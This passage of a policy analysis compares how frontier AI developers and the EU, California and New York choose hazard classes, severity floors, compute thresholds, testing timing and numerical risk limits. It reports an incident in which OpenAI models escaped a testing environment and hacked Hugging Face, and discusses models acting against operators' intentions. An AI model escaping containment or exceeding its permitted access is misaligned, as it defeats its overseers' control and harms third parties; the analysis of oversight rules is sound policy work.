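Anthropic's four rows list the catastrophic risks it says it prioritises most. The policy contains no criteria for choosing them, but it requires the company to explain its criteria in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

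In California, legislators chose the hazard classes and wrote them into the statute. They excluded harm from information already publicly available in much the same form, an exclusion similar in effect to OpenAI's requirement that a harm be new. A statutory list is harder for a company to shorten than its own list, but it is also slower to extend when a new hazard appears.

### How severe the harm must be

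California's definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's main framework sets its threshold much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that means only 2,000 people or $200 billion, OpenAI's thresholds are 40 and 200 times as high as California's. A disaster that killed 500 people would exceed California's threshold for deaths and injuries but not OpenAI's.

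OpenAI's governance framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident as examples of severe harm. These figures are close to California's, but unlike the statute, the framework does not mention serious injuries. The company thus has two definitions of severe harm, one for its own policy and one for regulators.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a legal one, to refer to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deliberately does not define the term with a number. Its row on novel chemical and biological weapons is a little more specific and covers weapons that could cause events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. Google distinguishes "severe" harm from merely "significant" harm but quantifies neither.

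Outsiders can check a numerical floor more easily, but it can produce odd results in some cases, especially when it applies to a single incident. If criminals use a model in 1,000 unrelated ransomware attacks that each destroy $5 million of property, the total is $5 billion, but no single attack comes near California's floor. A definition without a number avoids this problem but has a larger one, because outsiders can't be sure what it covers. The earlier example of a misuse that would kill 10,000 people is clearly above the floors of OpenAI and California, but nobody outside Anthropic can say with confidence whether it would count as a fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

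These floors mainly determine which scenarios justify a class, but they also affect where a company sets its capability thresholds. A high floor does not exclude smaller attacks from testing entirely. Once OpenAI tracks cyberattack because of the damage the worst attack could do, its tests may also reveal abilities that help with much smaller ones.

### One attack under different lists

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into the control systems of several factories. Gang members choose the targets and approve each step. The attack wrecks $3 billion worth of machinery but hurts nobody.

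The attack falls under the EU's cyber offence category. It did three times the minimum damage set by California's statute, but it still falls outside that statute's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a cyberattack only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here the gang was supervising. The model also did not help make a weapon of mass destruction or evade its user's control. The same damage would have counted if the gang had given the model a goal and left it to work alone.

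A cyberattack that caused $3 billion in harm would fall well below the minimum in OpenAI's main framework, although that framework covers cyberattacks. OpenAI's governance framework would cover it. Google also includes cyberattacks, but would have to judge whether the harm was severe. The attack falls outside all four rows of Anthropic's main policy, though Anthropic's Californian framework covers the general hazard.

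The choice of definition can also affect what testers look for. A developer concerned only with California's definition would test whether its model can carry out an attack by itself. One that follows the EU Code also needs to test how much the model helps a person who remains in charge. A model might do badly on its own and still be very useful to a skilled criminal, so testing only whether it can attack by itself could miss much of the danger.

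### Why manipulation is on only some lists

OpenAI used to test how persuasive its models were, but in April 2025 it stopped treating persuasion as a risk category, even though its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company said it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release (Fortune, 2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the change for downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

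OpenAI's main argument in the governance framework is that tests before release are the wrong tool for much of this hazard. Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a model changes someone's mind, but the effect of an influence operation also depends on how many fake accounts the operator controls, which audiences it reaches and whether anyone exposes it. Laboratory tests reveal little about these factors, while the developer may be able to see signs of an operation in how customers use the model.

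Recent evidence partly supports this argument. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using its Claude models to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company found this activity through its monitoring, and in October 2026 it gathered its scattered rules on deception into one section of its usage policy. But monitoring can miss campaigns, and a developer cannot monitor customers this way if it has published the model for anyone to download and run.

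Google's threshold instead concerns a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations while interacting with them. This is an ability of the model itself, so it is easier to test than the success of a whole campaign. Google still labels the threshold exploratory. It also argues against very costly protection of such models from theft, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself in other ways.

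Manipulation fits the Californian definition poorly, since a shift in public opinion does not usually cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. It fits the EU's definition much better, because that includes harm to society as a whole. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation, alongside weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy and loss of control.

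The EU Code seems to be the main reason manipulation has returned to OpenAI's documents. OpenAI's governance framework divides each of the other three classes into three risk tiers but gives manipulation none, calling its approach exploratory. The framework therefore sets no level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards or delay a release.

### What the lists leave out

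Some harms build up through many small decisions. Suppose employers use one model to screen job applications, including 10 million a year from members of a minority. If a bias in the model makes each of those applications one percentage point less likely to lead to an interview, the applicants lose 100,000 interviews a year. There is no single incident, and the pattern may go unnoticed.

Hiring discrimination by an AI system would meet two of OpenAI's criteria. It is plausible, and testers could measure it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It would fail the other three because it is below the severity floor, it is not new (employers discriminated long before AI), and the developer could correct the bias later. The same reasoning would exclude many other gradual harms, such as a slow loss of privacy or of trust in public information. None of the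 five lists includes discrimination as a class.

The EU's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed large-scale discrimination among its main systemic risks, but the next draft made assessing it optional. Members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the AI Act objected in a letter to the European Commission in March 2025. They argued that the Act already required the most powerful developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code of practice should not make this voluntary.

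Some researchers also use a broader definition of systemic risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, included specialists in democratic processes and discrimination as well as in weapons and critical infrastructure. The respondents considered many different safeguards both effective and technically feasible, which suggests that developers can do something about the less dramatic harms too. However, the survey measured expert opinion, not whether the safeguards work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, also includes fundamental rights and society at large in its definition of systemic risk.

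One argument for a narrow list is that delaying a release is a drastic measure, which makes most sense for harms that nobody could reverse. Developers can often observe gradual harms and correct them while people are using the model. Hiring discrimination also depends heavily on how an employer sets up its screening system, which the model's developer may never see, and existing law already makes the employer responsible. Each new class needs specialists, scenarios and tests, so a long list could take attention away from the worst dangers. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, saying it wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures instead of expanding it to cover every obligation.

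Anthropic and Google both say that they handle other harms elsewhere, Anthropic through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and Google through its wider responsibility practices. Whether the narrow list is adequate depends partly on how well these arrangements work. A usage policy can forbid customers to discriminate, but it will not reveal a bias they have not noticed. Someone has to test for that bias, and a hazard class is useful partly because it makes somebody responsible for the testing.

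A reasonable policy would let only the gravest harms block a release, but still require named tests, with published results, for discrimination and similar risks. The EU Code allows this, because it requires developers to consider risks beyond the four it names. That requirement has changed little at OpenAI so far. Its governance framework, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, lists only the four required classes.

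## Which models must be tested, and when

Defining a hazard class leaves open which models need testing for it. Full tests are expensive, and most models are too weak for the results to matter, so lawmakers want a cheap first filter. In Europe and the United States, they have mostly chosen the amount of computing used to train a model.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26, ten times as many. The American figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

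### Why lawmakers chose computing

A developer can work out a model's total training compute before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that could each perform 10^15 operations a second, but achieve 40% of that, reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so they know early whether a planned model will cross the threshold. The AI Act relies on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

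Training compute is also hard to dispute. For a standard design, the total number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. An auditor can check this result against an estimate based on the chips used. Test scores are easier to dispute because they depend on how well testers draw out the model's abilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends compute over test scores as the trigger, with tests used to adjust the threshold periodically.

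Training compute can help identify which models to test because it has risen along with capability for years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls it a useful proxy for capability. An expensive training run also suggests that the developer can afford the tests.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training compute only to select models for closer scrutiny. Tests and risk assessments then inform the choice of safeguards.

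### Exceptions to the EU line

A European developer can contest the presumption by sending the Commission, along with its notification, arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. A plausible candidate would be a model that used a great deal of computing but was trained so inefficiently that it is far less capable than the leading models.

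This argument should become easier to make over time. The presumption concerns "high-impact capabilities". *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) explains that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that matched the leaders in 2023 is well behind them now. The definition changes as models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it, which it can do through a delegated act, a faster procedure than passing a new law.

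The Commission can also give systemic-risk status to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A developer that disagrees can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

California has no similar way to reach a smaller model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, partly by excluding models below the computing threshold. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

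### How efficiency erodes the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. The rate is uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table gives the computing needed to match a model that originally took 10^25 operations.

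| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, three years ago. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer with the best current methods could now match a model that was at the threshold then, using less than a twentieth of the computing. The estimates are averages over many kinds of ability, and developers don't benefit equally because companies keep some methods secret. The companies with the best methods can stay furthest below the threshold while matching such a model, and they also tend to have the most capable models.

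Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. That figure reportedly includes the training that follows the initial run, according to a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). California's statute also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so some of the world's most capable models seem to fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model.

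A developer that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer under California's law, and one commenter in the same discussion infers that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than that. But the law's reporting duties apply to frontier models, so such a developer may have no legal duty to report on a highly capable model that took less computing. Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 covers more of these models, including any that took 5 × 10^25 operations, half the Californian threshold.

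Efficiency is one of several ways around the filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three others:

- Letting a model spend longer on each question can make it much more capable without any further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing legal thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to this kind of computing.
- A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model may be nearly as capable for much less computing.
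- Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original computing, yet it can change what a model will do. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing.

The number of models above the threshold keeps growing as chips become cheaper, even though some capable models drop below it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models have usually been too high, so forecasts based on such estimates may be too high as well. Still, a regulator that checks each model individually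 would have far more work than in 2023.

These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that it must be lowered if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Epoch AI argues that regulators must either handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold. Lowering it would cover many harmless models, while raising it would exempt more of the dangerous ones. No single number solves both problems, although the EU's fixed threshold with exceptions in both directions comes closer than California's approach.

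Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the industry, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that this threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a model would escape scrutiny once competitors had built larger ones, even though it was no safer than before. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

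### Other ways to choose

An alternative to a compute threshold is to measure a model's abilities directly. A federal scheme in the United States already does this for hacking, using a classified set of tests. A good test detects improvements from distillation or more efficient training, which a compute threshold misses. But a developer can't run a test until the model exists. Tests also need frequent updating. Ho and colleagues note that models reach top scores on most tests within years or even months, after which those tests no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

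OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something between the two. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the proposal, which is based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The usual measure of this is perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects gains from better training methods.

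Pachocki intended the perplexity measure to limit how fast companies advance. Each limit would hold until companies could understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure could also determine which models to test. Kaplan supports sharing the data but notes that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and make up the lost capability through reinforcement learning. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game.

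User counts measure a model's exposure rather than its ability. A less capable model with 100 million users might do more damage than a more capable one with a thousand. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, and the Commission may consider this when deciding the model's status. But nobody can count users before release, so this filter suits a second round of testing better than the first. It would also miss a model that caused harm inside the company that built it.

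California sets a revenue threshold in addition to its computing threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that legislators raised from $100 million while considering the bill. This protects small companies from costs they might struggle to meet. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, especially when investors may put billions into a company before it sells much. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world and still be exempt from publishing a safety framework.

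#### The two-part trigger

Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, proposes combining general ability with evidence of harmful tendencies. The study is an outside expert's opinion, and the Commission has not adopted it. It recommends two rounds of testing:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a set of inexpensive ability tests, along with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control.
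2. A model that scores above a minimum, or that its developer intends for a sensitive field such as medicine, goes on to detailed tests for hazards such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Warning signs in the quick checks can also send it to this round.

The second part is needed because a model can be unremarkable overall and still be dangerous in one respect. The order of the rounds partly defeats this purpose. The quick checks in the first round cover manipulation and loss of control, so a model with modest general scores but unusual knowledge of biology might pass them and never reach the test that would have revealed the problem. Adding a short check for each hazard class to the first round would close most of this gap, though it would take more work.

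Someone also has to decide how much bad behaviour triggers the heavier duties. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a public set of safety tests. A strict limit on that test would impose those duties on a large part of the industry. The study suggests that experts review the tests and limits every six months, which would be much faster than amending a statute.

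### When a model needs testing again

Companies update their models so often that repeating every test for each update would be impractical. Under one of the more detailed published rules, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the improvement could materially weaken its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

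To check the first condition, Google compares model versions after each round of later training by their origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general tests. To check the second, it may run shorter, automated versions of its danger tests. Google can also screen models that are not at the frontier, because a smaller model may have gained a specialised ability.

Google compares each new version of a model with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small changes can't add up unnoticed. If each of five updates improves performance by 4%, no single update looks important, but the fifth version is about 22% better than the last fully assessed one.

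The rule has two weaknesses. Its second condition depends on the company's own judgement at a time when a full assessment might delay a release. The comparison also follows a round of training, so it could miss a change that involves no training, such as connecting a model to new tools or letting it work much longer on each task. Google tries to allow for likely tools and extra computing when it first tests a model, but it can't foresee every product that someone will build. It would be sensible to also treat any large increase in a model's access or running time as a reason to test again.

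### Testing before internal use

Most of these rules set public release as the deadline for testing. This made sense when the main danger was misuse by customers, but employees may use a new model for months before release, often giving it access to valuable code and powerful computers. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could cause damage by pursuing its own aims.

An incident in July 2026 has strengthened the case for earlier testing. OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the breach. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

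Existing rules treat internal use unevenly. *Beyond Training* points to exemptions in the AI Act for internal deployment. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally and to send the state summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Google requires an acceptable level of remaining risk before "high-risk internal deployment" of models that could greatly speed up AI research or act against their operators' intentions. For misuse by outsiders, it requires this only before external release.

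Fully testing every version of a model before internal use would slow research, including research on safety, because developers produce many intermediate versions and have to run each one to learn anything about it. Employees are also fewer than customers and easier to monitor. A workable rule would therefore require a short screening before wide internal access, and a full assessment before a model gets sensitive permissions or does much of the company's research.

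Even that would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the models escaped during a test. Testers need to contain a model securely before they know how capable it is, so they have to base the first precautions on a forecast. The amount of computing used to train the model is useful for this forecast because it is known in advance.

### Duties to test and duties to publish

European law mainly requires companies to test their models, while American state laws mainly require them to publish a framework explaining how they handle risk. These duties are easy to confuse because most frameworks promise tests.

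Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delay separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and do not change the 10^25 threshold.

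SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a summary in the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and tell the state about safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework and send the state their risk assessments. The law does not prescribe any particular test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check.

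The framework still has legal force, since a large developer must follow what it publishes and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises thorough testing and skips it has broken the law, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague and promise little.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports,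 and argues that this is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The federal government has a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking ability. It resulted from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and officials completed it by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A model that reaches a classified level of hacking ability becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

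The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the scheme because the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models instead. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the standard is sensible, and developers can decline to take part.

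| Measure | How it selects models or developers | Duty to test | Duty to publish a framework | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or by Commission decision | Yes | Public summary where needed, for companies that sign the Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Yes, for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
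| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large developers | Similar to California | Yes, for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of hacking ability | Voluntary | No | Framework completed in August 2026 |

California may soon require testing. In November a state report proposed mandatory standards and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor Newsom had recently signed two laws that prepare for outside checks, one on independent verification organisations and one creating a register of AI auditors. On 7 December legislators introduced several more bills, which Mowshowitz examines in *RTFB* (2026). One of them, SB 27, would regulate internal use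 directly by making companies wait before using a new model for their own AI research. None of these bills has passed.

Several proposals are also before Congress, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

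All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would instead override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. It could therefore conflict with the testing rules now under discussion in California. Any federal bill that has not passed before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

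## Deciding how much risk is too much

Once a law or a company's own policy has selected a model for testing, somebody still has to set a risk limit, the level of risk that would rule out its release. A complete limit specifies a harm, a probability and a period, for example "no more than a one in a million chance a year that people use our models to kill 10,000 or more". A promise never to release a model that poses "severe risk" specifies none of these.

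The right number also depends on which risks the limit covers and over what period. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American rocket launches, where separate limits of 30 in a million once applied to explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them, which left the total about the same. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit the business year, but it would miss an attack that took several years to prepare.

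### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per flight-hour.

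According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

The UK's general safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same two boundaries for the public in other industries. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) compares the lower figure with a background risk of death from all causes of about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. HSE admits that the upper limit rarely matters in practice, because most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for instance, the yearly risk of dying from a domestic gas accident in Great Britain was about one in 1.5 million.

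These bands describe the risk to one exposed person, so they poorly suit a technology that could affect everyone. If all eight billion people faced a "broadly acceptable" annual risk of death of one in a million, about 8,000 would die each year.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British operators whose risk falls between the two boundaries must still reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

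HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, shows how to apply the test with numbers. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, so a measure that would prevent one death every 20 years on average is worth £82,500 a year. If the risk is near the "broadly acceptable" boundary, the operator might reasonably refuse to pay much more than that. Near the "unacceptable" boundary, the operator should be willing to pay several times as much. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten times, or £825,000 a year, but doesn't specify how the multiple should rise between the two boundaries.

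Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and say it causes excessive caution and holds back innovation. It would be vaguer still for AI, because HSE expects operators to start from recognised good practice. The chemical industry has built this up over decades, whereas Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI. Even so, the rule would change what a developer has to prove, because a company whose model was just inside the limit would still have to add any further safeguard that cost little for the protection it gave. HSE is now reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of the wider framework.

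### One accident that kills 10,000 people

Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. As a guide, HSE treats an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to local residents, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the value applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a stadium crush, so applying it to AI can only illustrate the method.

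The limit of one in 5,000 a year applies to an event that kills 50 people. Extending it to an event that kills 10,000, 200 times as many, requires a rule for how the limit should shrink as deaths increase. If it shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, dividing by 200 gives one in a million a year. If it shrinks with the square of that number, dividing by 200 × 200, or 40,000, gives one in 200 million a year.

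| How the limit falls | Yearly limit for 50 deaths | Yearly limit for 10,000 deaths | Equal share for each of five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million |
| With the square of deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 5 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

We cannot determine by measurement which rule is right. Under the proportional rule, a death counts the same whether the person dies alone or with thousands of others, so both accidents in the table have the same expected toll at the limit, 0.01 deaths a year. The squared rule treats the larger accident as 40,000 times as bad, although it kills only 200 times as many people. Someone might defend this because a huge disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities. But a regulator following the squared rule may spend money on preventing one large accident when the same money would have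 saved more lives if spent on preventing many small ones.

Regulators disagree about how much stricter the limits should be for larger accidents. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear industry uses a squared rule with a stricter starting point, which limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10,000 people to one in 100 billion. HSE used the proportional rule in guidance it has since withdrawn, and noted there that research had questioned building extra aversion to large accidents into the formula. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgements about disproportionate cost should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Koessler and colleagues report that acceptable yearly probabilities for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

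The choice of rule can decide a case when the evidence is inconclusive. The misuse discussed earlier would also kill 10,000 people, and experts' estimates of its yearly probability range from one in a million to one in a thousand. Under the proportional limit, only the lowest estimate passes, and just barely. Under the squared limit, even that estimate is 200 times too high, so the developer could reject the risk without resolving the experts' disagreement.

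### Dividing the limit among developers

If five developers each reached the proportional limit, the combined chance of disaster would be about five in a million a year. To keep the total at one in a million, each would have to stay below one in five million. Aviation similarly divides its accident target among 100 possible failures.

HSE's guide value applies to each major industrial activity separately, so it illustrates what happens without such a division. By 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites were above the guide value. If all 1,400 had been exactly at it, the country could have expected an accident killing at least 50 people about every three and a half years.

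Caputo and colleagues argue that society accepts risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion concerns each company's own process. Dividing the acceptable risk equally among developers is simple, but it treats a small laboratory like one with a billion users, and each share has to shrink whenever another developer enters the market. A regulator could instead set shares by number of users or let developers trade them, though either would require trustworthy estimates of each company's risk.

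### Arguments for and against limits in AI

Koessler and colleagues favour risk limits mainly because they address harm itself, while a model's abilities are only a proxy for it. This is right in principle, but in practice a limit protects the public only if it reflects the public's view of acceptable harm, and a company may set itself a looser one.

Limits can also help a developer spend its safety budget consistently. Suppose its threshold for chemical weapons allows one expected death a year and its threshold for cyberattacks allows 20. Moving some effort from chemistry to cybersecurity might then save lives, but the developer wouldn't notice this unless it measured both risks in the same unit. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would reveal the mismatch even without a limit. The comparison also assumes that both estimates are about equally reliable, which is doubtful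 when one type of hazard has a long record of incidents and the other has almost none.

A limit is also supposed to make companies act when the estimated risk is too high, but this argument is weakened by Koessler and colleagues' recommendation that limits should for now inform decisions without determining them. They suggest, for example, that exceeding a limit could require a company to notify its board or a regulator. The company may still continue unless the board or regulator can and will stop the release.

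Setting the limit in advance should make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But a company can change its own rules more easily than it could drop a limit set in law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them in cyber tests, and the final policy it published in August left the thresholds out.

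The remaining argument for risk limits is that they let a regulator set the acceptable risk without prescribing safeguards that may soon be obsolete. They also give companies a reason to find cheaper and better safeguards. However, the regulator has to check every company's risk estimates, and perhaps make its own.

The most serious objection is that the estimates are unreliable. This is a good reason not to rely on a precise comparison between an estimate and a limit. It is a weaker reason for having no limit at all, since even a very wide range of estimates sometimes falls entirely on one side of the limit, as it did under the squared rule.

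Another objection is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with countless effects that its supplier can't foresee and arguably shouldn't have to answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem and do not hold people responsible for everything they help to cause. A regulator could restrict the limit to large single events for which no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, could be held accountable. This makes the limit workable but leaves out the gradual harms that most hazard lists already neglect.

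Limits may also tempt companies to underestimate risk. One remedy is to have outside assessors each judge only one step of an attack, so that none controls the final estimate. This separation matters because small biases multiply. If an attack has five steps and each assessor understates the probability of their step by 20%, the overall estimate falls by about two-thirds.

People disagree about how to value a life, how much to care about future generations and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. These disagreements will continue, but companies already answer such questions, without saying so, whenever they release a model. The difficulty of agreeing on a limit is a reason to start discussing it early, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

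### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as the extra $1 million of yearly losses in the earlier ransomware example. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit this increase when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattack. For a new danger, such as an AI system acting against human control, there is no baseline to subtract.

They add that the increase should be measured as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

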